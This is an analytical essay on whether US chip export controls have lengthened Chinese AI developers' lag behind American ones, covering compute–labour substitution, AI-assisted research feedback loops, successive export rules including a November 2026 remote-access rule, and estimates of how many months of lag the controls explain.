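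Remarks attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggest the same distinction. In a leaked transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, translated by The Low Down, he says that exploratory research needs mostly ideas and very few chips. But in minutes reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he attributes every American advantage in talent, models and applications to compute. Liang hasn't confirmed either document, and Fortune (2026) says Bloomberg could not vouch for the posts about the meeting.

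### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

A developer short of chips could hire more or better researchers to choose experiments carefully and learn more from small ones. How well this works depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between compute and labour. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The higher σ is, the more easily compute and labour can replace each other.

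Suppose that research effort $F$ depends equally on compute $K$ and labour $L$:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of $K \times L$, and when σ is 0, only the scarcer input counts. The table shows a follower with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Follower's research effort, relative to its rival | Researchers it would need to match the rival |
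|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. One version of their model gave 2.58 and the other gave −0.10, which are close to the top and bottom rows of the table. (A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

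The two versions give different results because they measure compute differently. The baseline version counts raw compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that labour's share of their costs fell. This suggests that compute can easily replace labour.

The other version counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each computing operation became cheaper. Labour's share of costs still fell, which suggests that companies couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers.

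Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but a change in it over time would. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is uncertain too, since calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, just below the level at which compute and labour count as substitutes.

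Even if the near-zero estimate is right, it may not apply directly to a follower, because Whitfill and Wu measure experiments relative to a company's own training runs. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can run just as many experiments if it trains models a tenth of the size. It runs short only when it tries to train a model as large as the leader's.

The evidence on experiments varies in quality. Epoch AI has roughly measured spending at a few companies. Estimates of how a shortage affects the pace of research come only from models based on weak data, and Lin's account is anecdotal.

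### AI systems that help with research

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, which also takes compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer short of chips has to take that compute from its experiments or its customers.

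This could make a shortage more harmful than the table suggests. If AI systems did all the research labour and both developers' models were equally efficient, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would have a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the labour. Its research effort would then be a tenth of its rival's, whatever the elasticity of substitution between experiments and labour.

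Its progress might be less than ten times slower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a model in which doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show how much a lack of experiments would slow the AI systems' research.

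In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Better methods produce more capable models, which then help researchers find better methods. They estimate that this loop could keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff or compute if each additional ECI point made R&D at least 15% more productive.

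The threshold comes from two rough estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research effort seems to raise efficiency by about 1%. Developers need about 15% more effective compute to gain one ECI point. If a one-point gain raises research effort by 15%, efficiency eventually rises by about 15% too, which is enough to gain another point.

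Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper says the fourfold claim is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. The paper also says the effect is probably getting stronger, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

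A loop below the threshold can still compound the gap between two developers, but only up to a limit. At 9%, each point of lead provides about 60% of the research advantage needed for another point. A compute advantage worth 5 points would bring 3 more through better research, those 3 would bring another 1.8, and so on, approaching a total of 12.5. If AI has only doubled productivity, the total would be about 7. These figures extend the paper's model to two developers that learn nothing from each other, and the extra points would take time to accumulate.

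Above 15%, the gap no longer has a limit, because each point of lead would eventually bring more than one further point. The gap would keep growing even if the follower gained access to as many chips as the leader. Amodei considered such a durable lead possible. The paper likewise warns that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

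This effect could be weaker if AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI eliminates nearly all the compute that one of them needs, overall efficiency can at most double. New methods may also improve efficiency only in training runs that use more compute, as the evidence on scale-dependent efficiency suggests. Chips would then limit progress again. That would prevent a runaway lead but would hardly help a developer that lacks chips.

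A follower could also benefit from the leader's discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that share improvements and finds that progress can become self-amplifying for the group even when it isn't for any single member. The more developers publish, sell access to their models or lose staff to one another, the less the leader alone would benefit from a strong feedback loop.

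Followers can build such loops too. In the leaked transcript, Liang says the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company develop the one after it. He adds that AI is already very useful in this work, but only alongside people.

The argument that AI-assisted research will widen the capability gap between developers has so far relied mainly on modeling. The productivity figures used in that modeling are largely self-reported, and no published study compares how much restricted and unrestricted developers gain from their own AI systems.

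### Revenue

The leading American companies benefit from a loop in which sales pay for more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has obtained more compute to meet rapidly growing demand, and that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

But companies also raise money from investors, who care about future earnings as well as current sales. DeepSeek is an extreme example of a company that raised money despite low revenue. The Information reports that its revenue had reached $70 million as of July 2026, ten times the 2025 figure. According to Zhang, it had just raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, roughly a hundred times that revenue.

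But investors' money has not closed the gap. Anthropic spent more than they invested on compute in the first half of 2026 alone. According to the unconfirmed minutes, Liang said that the largest current models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all the new money on compute.

Export controls can also make revenue matter less to a follower. If a company can't legally buy the best chips, its sales have little effect on how many of them it gets. It can still use the money to buy domestic chips or, where the rules allow, to rent foreign ones. The loop is probably stronger for the leader, which can spend each additional dollar on the newest hardware.

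*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this loop in its theory but doesn't estimate its strength. Outsiders can see some companies' revenue and spending, but nobody has measured how much revenue Chinese developers lose because they lack chips. The evidence that they are giving up customers is anecdotal. For example, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot reads while it prioritised training.

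### Researchers

Qian argues that compute shortages make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit researchers from the United States, because the researchers would have less freedom to test new ideas. Chinese companies also pay only about an eighth of what American developers offer. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This period began three years before the chip controls, and the figure doesn't show how much compute, pay, or people's usual reluctance to move abroad each contributed.

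Some researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones, including Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tencent. At the January conference he named chip manufacturing as a main bottleneck, but he thought it mattered more that too few people in China were willing to take big research risks. If he is right, more chips would solve only part of the problem.

Lin announced on 4 March 2026 that he was leaving Qwen, and several core members of his team followed, according to EqualOcean. Its report doesn't mention compute as a reason, although Lin had complained about it two months earlier.

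Some evidence also suggests that individual Chinese researchers may not have much less compute to work with. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. According to the unconfirmed minutes, DeepSeek uses about a twentieth of the compute of leading American companies. If both figures are right, it has roughly as much compute per employee as those companies do. But headcounts include people who don't do research, so compute per researcher could still differ considerably.

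The evidence that a compute shortage drives researchers away is therefore anecdotal, and none of it shows that more people left as the compute gap grew. Liang reportedly expects the general shortage of AI talent to last only two or three years, because companies can train people quickly. He also told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling training data, and that time limited this work more than money or chips did. Easing the export controls would do little to speed up the labelling.

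## Did restricting chips cause the lag?

US export controls have probably lengthened China's lag, but Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began, and nobody has measured how many months the controls added. Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals, and distillation may have kept them closer to those rivals than their own compute would have allowed. The rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access offers the best chance so far to separate these causes, though new models are unlikely to show its effects before the second half of 2027.

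### What a fair test would compare

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first controls, and no Chinese model passed it on the ECI until May 2024. The controls did not take away chips that Chinese companies already owned, and five months of lost purchases can hardly explain a delay of more than a year. Smaller budgets and different management decisions are more likely reasons for most of that first lag.

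The effect of the controls is the difference between the actual lag and the lag that China would have had without them. Nobody can observe the second lag, so an analyst needs a stand-in for it. The simplest is the lag before each rule, but a lag can change for many reasons in the same year. A better test compares developers that a rule hits hard with similar developers that it barely affects:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{exposed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{unexposed}}$$

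Suppose the time between major releases goes from 6 to 12 months for a developer exposed to the rule, and from 6 to 8 months for an unexposed one. A before-and-after comparison of the exposed developer would put the rule's effect at six months. Subtracting the two-month increase that both developers share reduces the estimate to four. This works only if both intervals would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so the developers should have similar budgets, staff and access to distillation.

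The test also has to count the chips that developers received, because the date of a rule doesn't reliably show when, or whether, they lost compute. Companies can buy extra chips before a rule starts and smuggle or rent them afterwards, and the Chinese government can refuse chips that the US government allows.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the October 2022 export rule. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* links the rule to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. He wanted to replace the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips with keeping "as large of a lead as possible". Because that goal concerns chips, the rule could have met it even if Chinese models had kept pace.

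The rule covered Nvidia's H100, but its limits were based partly on the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Heim calls this a specification error that enabled DeepSeek's rise. Chinese companies could still buy chips with about the same arithmetic speed for another year, so the models they trained on those chips are poor evidence about the effects of a severe shortage.

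BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing link speed with *performance density*, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). TPP is the chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The rule's main limits cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023).

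The density limit stops manufacturers from replacing one powerful chip with several weaker ones. A chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 8. If a manufacturer split it into four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600, but the density would still be 8, so the rule would cover them. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The H800 does arithmetic at about the same speed, so it was now far over the TPP limit too.

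Most of these changes took effect on 17 November 2023. According to the Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the new rules also stopped Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, and many then turned to renting computing power in South-East Asia.

In January 2025, a little over a year after China lost access to new H800s, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 brought the lag below four months, which was unusually short. This was probably because DeepSeek still had the H800s it had already acquired, not because the restriction had helped China.

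### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 Washington also banned the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits. It reversed the ban in July. The H20 is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, and the shortage was most visible in running them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose to the top of leaderboards in July, but that the company acknowledged complaints about the model's speed within days. The ban was short and did not keep all banned chips out of China, where about $1 billion worth had arrived since April.

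DeepSeek postponed a model that summer, and the press gave two explanations. Mint cites a report in The Information that the company wanted to avoid similar problems with slow service. The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* relays that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to use the chips, that Huawei sent engineers to help, and that DeepSeek eventually returned to Nvidia chips for training. If The Information is right, the American controls probably caused the delay. If the Financial Times is right, Beijing shares the blame, although without the controls it would have had less reason to promote Huawei's chips.

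The lag more than doubled during 2025. This is consistent with the controls starting to hurt, but a three-month break in supplies of a chip used mainly for serving users is a weak explanation for the increase. DeepSeek's failed training run and rapid progress by American companies may have contributed.

BIS may also have loosened the controls in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this gave Chinese companies a way to obtain advanced chips outside China, and that it is unclear how many they got. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) maintained that an older rule had required licences for those companies all along. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

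BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that the agency would review applications to export the H200 to China case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) required exporters to have every shipment tested in the United States and buyers to screen the people who would use the chips remotely. It also capped shipments to China at half of a product's US volume. But Beijing in effect blocked the imports and few H200s arrived, so we can't tell from the approval what a large supply of them would have done.

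The lag still fell by about a third between January and September 2026. Chinese companies were gaining access to a lot of rented capacity in Malaysia and Indonesia at the time, which may have mattered more than the H20 or the H200. But in the November Hindustan Times article, unnamed engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. Chinese developers could have gained on American ones and still progressed more slowly than they would have with more chips.

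### Why effects arrive late

A developer banned from buying new chips keeps the ones it has, so its compute stops growing but doesn't fall. If a rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of the rival's compute to the developer's is unchanged when the ban begins and 2.5 times as large a year later.

Companies can also buy before restrictions take effect. News of the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked that July, and Heim says Chinese companies stockpiled enough to meet their needs for the next few years. When a developer does lose chips, the effect on its models appears only once it would have installed those chips, trained a model on them and released it, and training alone can take several months.

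How long a stockpile lasts depends on how fast training runs grow. If a developer owns $S$ times as many chips as its latest run used, and the compute in its runs grows by a factor of $g$ each year, it can go without new chips for

$$T = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

years. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3 in late 2024 and reportedly had about 50,000, so $S$ is about 24. If its runs had grown fivefold a year, like those at the frontier, the stockpile would have lasted two years, until about the end of 2026. At the 2.2-fold growth between V3 and V4 Pro, it would last four years, until about the end of 2028. (The calculation assumes runs of equal length and equally good chips. It also assumes that DeepSeek could use its whole stockpile for one run, so the real dates are probably earlier.)

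These dates help to test the claim that the controls have not affected models yet. That claim is testable only if it specifies which chips will run out and the year when the shortage should start to hold models back. On these figures, DeepSeek's 2024 stockpile could not explain a short lag in 2029. Newly smuggled or rented chips would delay the shortage, so a useful forecast also has to include an estimate of how many will arrive.

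### The November 2026 rule

The new rule is a better test of whether chip restrictions cause a lag than the earlier ones, because developers can't stockpile rented chips and lose the compute as soon as they lose access. The rule also has a clear starting date and affects some Chinese developers much more than others.

The rule requires licences for chips that give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together and that the rule also covers access through an intermediary. Chips already in a foreign data centre can also need a new authorization if the operator starts using them to provide this access.

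Jones Day adds that the rule covers remote access for training models that a supplier then provides to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports its imports monthly.

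The rule requires licences for the chips but does not ban them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, operators that already provide covered services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will review requests case by case.

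The threshold still allows sizeable training runs. If 750 H100s worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, they could repeat V3's training in about five months. V4 Pro's pre-training would take over 14 months, and a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a rough guess for Kimi K3, would take about two and a half years. A developer could perhaps rent several smaller, unlinked clusters for experiments and serving users, but it couldn't easily combine them for one large run. The rule should therefore affect flagship models most.

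The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. If a court limited the rule, the loss of compute could be smaller or shorter than developers now expect.

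### What companies expect

The early reports are mostly forecasts, and several come from unnamed people.

| Developer | Reported effect | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Two unnamed people |
| Zhipu | The new rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later | One of those two people |
| Moonshot | Major releases could come 12 months or more apart instead of six, if it loses all overseas compute | One unnamed person |
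| ByteDance | Bankers are reassessing loans for Nvidia chips that it planned to use through Aolani Cloud | One unnamed person |
| Tencent | Training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and updates will be late | Martin Lau, its president |
| Alibaba | Its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years | Eddie Wu, its chief executive |

Lau's statement is the strongest of these because he made it openly, on a call with analysts. According to the Hindustan Times, observers believe that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. If Tencent expects delays despite its stockpile, smaller developers may have worse problems. But Lau was making a forecast, and the head of a listed company has reason to lower investors' expectations before a difficult year.

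The delay reported so far to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 probably has little to do with the rule. The model was due in the month the rule took effect, and existing providers don't need licences until February. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A further delay into 2027 would be more relevant evidence of the rule's effect.

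Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next flagship, K4, would arrive around January 2027, but the person familiar with its operations expects it around mid-2027. The person also said that computing capacity in China could not make up for the loss. Moonshot is also trying to rent more compute in Europe, according to another unnamed person, but the rule applies there too.

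Longer intervals would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot is $L$ months behind on the day it releases a model. Until the next release, the lag grows by one month every month, as long as the frontier keeps moving. With releases $T$ months apart, the average lag is

$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

Releasing models every 12 months instead of every six would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag and six months to its lag just before each release. China's lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

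Many Chinese companies would notice little change. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few companies building AI applications train their own specialised models, and that those few don't need very powerful chips.

### Lost chips or lost distillation?

American developers were making distillation harder just as Washington restricted remote access, so a delay in 2027 could come from either. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to slow post-training first, which matters most for smaller releases between flagships. He expects the remote-access limits to slow the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

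Comparing Chinese developers could also help separate the effects of chips and distillation. Lin quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu of distillation. If Moonshot's and Alibaba's flagship models fall much further behind than Zhipu's, the loss of rented chips is a likely cause. If all three fall behind by similar amounts, distillation becomes a better explanation.

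This would still be a rough test, because one unnamed source expects the rule to delay Zhipu too, and Alibaba has a stockpile of chips and makes some of its own. DeepSeek isn't a good unexposed comparison, because it is training V5 on Huawei's chips. If that run failed, as R2's reportedly did, DeepSeek would fall behind for reasons that have little to do with renting. Each company will also release only one or two flagships in 2027, so a single disappointing model could change the result.

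Developers can train on existing overseas clusters until at least mid-February, so a flagship released in the spring may have been pre-trained mostly on rented chips. The first models trained mainly under the new limits will probably appear in the second half of 2027. If Moonshot kept releasing strong flagships every six months through 2028 without large overseas clusters or more domestic chips, the claim that it depends on rented compute would be wrong.

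Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the performance gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks moving to domestic hardware could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to the controls. He says the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips perform.

### Developers without export controls

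Mistral, a French AI company, can buy Nvidia's best chips but has trailed the leading Chinese developers. In Epoch AI's late-2025 data, Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April, scored about the same as R1. The error ranges for Medium 3 and R1 come very close but don't overlap.

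This shows that a developer can fall behind without any export controls. The controls may still have held DeepSeek back, since it might have been further ahead of Mistral without them. Mistral was free to buy more chips but still needed the money to pay for them, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Medium 3, so Mistral may have used less compute than DeepSeek. Medium 3 may also have been a compromise between performance and cost, as its name suggests.

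xAI had both permission and money, yet its Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5, which took far less compute by Epoch AI's estimates. The contrast between Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 is greater. Grok 3 used an estimated 88 times as much compute, came out a month later and scored slightly lower, although the difference is within the margin of error. Part of the explanation is that R1 is a reasoning model, while Epoch AI's score for Grok 3 comes from a version that appears not to have used extended reasoning.

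More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, but it may still have helped xAI a lot. The company was founded in 2023, and within about two years its models were close to the frontier. Its large clusters may have made up for less refined methods, in which case xAI would have been further behind with DeepSeek's compute. Grok's scores alone can't rule that out, because they don't show what xAI would have built with fewer chips.

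R1 roughly matched Grok 3 with about 1% of the compute, so reaching that level doesn't require a training run as large as Grok 3's. Being the first to reach a new level may take more compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 all led the ECI at some point, and each used more compute than any of the Chinese models for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by late 2025. But three models are a small sample, and their developers had plenty of chips, so they had less reason to find out whether less compute would have been enough.

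### How many months could the controls explain?

The catch-up rates from earlier give a rough range. If the compute needed to reach a known capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a developer that loses a share $x$ of its compute falls behind by a further

$$\frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln r}$$

years. The table converts the result into months for three catch-up rates.

| Share of training compute lost to the controls | 15-fold a year | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
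|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Half | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 15 | 25 |

A fixed budget buys a third less compute if the cost of compute rises by 50%, which is similar to IFP's estimate of the extra cost of building a supercomputer from H200s. A larger loss is plausible because smuggled chips may raise costs by more than 50%, and some chips are not available at any price.

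A loss of nine tenths is much harder to believe. Even at the fastest rate in the table, it would have set Chinese developers back ten months, but their models trailed American ones by an average of only seven months between 2023 and 2025. Chinese developers would therefore have been ahead without the controls, which is unlikely given how much less they spend. The controls have probably reduced the compute that the leading Chinese developers use for their largest runs by much less than nine tenths, although they may have reduced China's total supply by more.

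If the loss was between a third and a half, the controls added between two and eight months to the lag. The lower half of that range is more plausible, because followers seem to catch up much faster than threefold a year. Mistral's record and China's lower spending also suggest that Chinese developers would have trailed without the controls. An effect of zero is unlikely, because developers were willing to smuggle chips and rent them abroad, and their engineers complained about shortages.

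If the November rule increased the loss from a third to a half, the estimate would rise by about two months at the sixfold rate. Kimi K3 cut China's measured lag by 2.7 months on the day of its release, so one strong model could hide a two-month effect.
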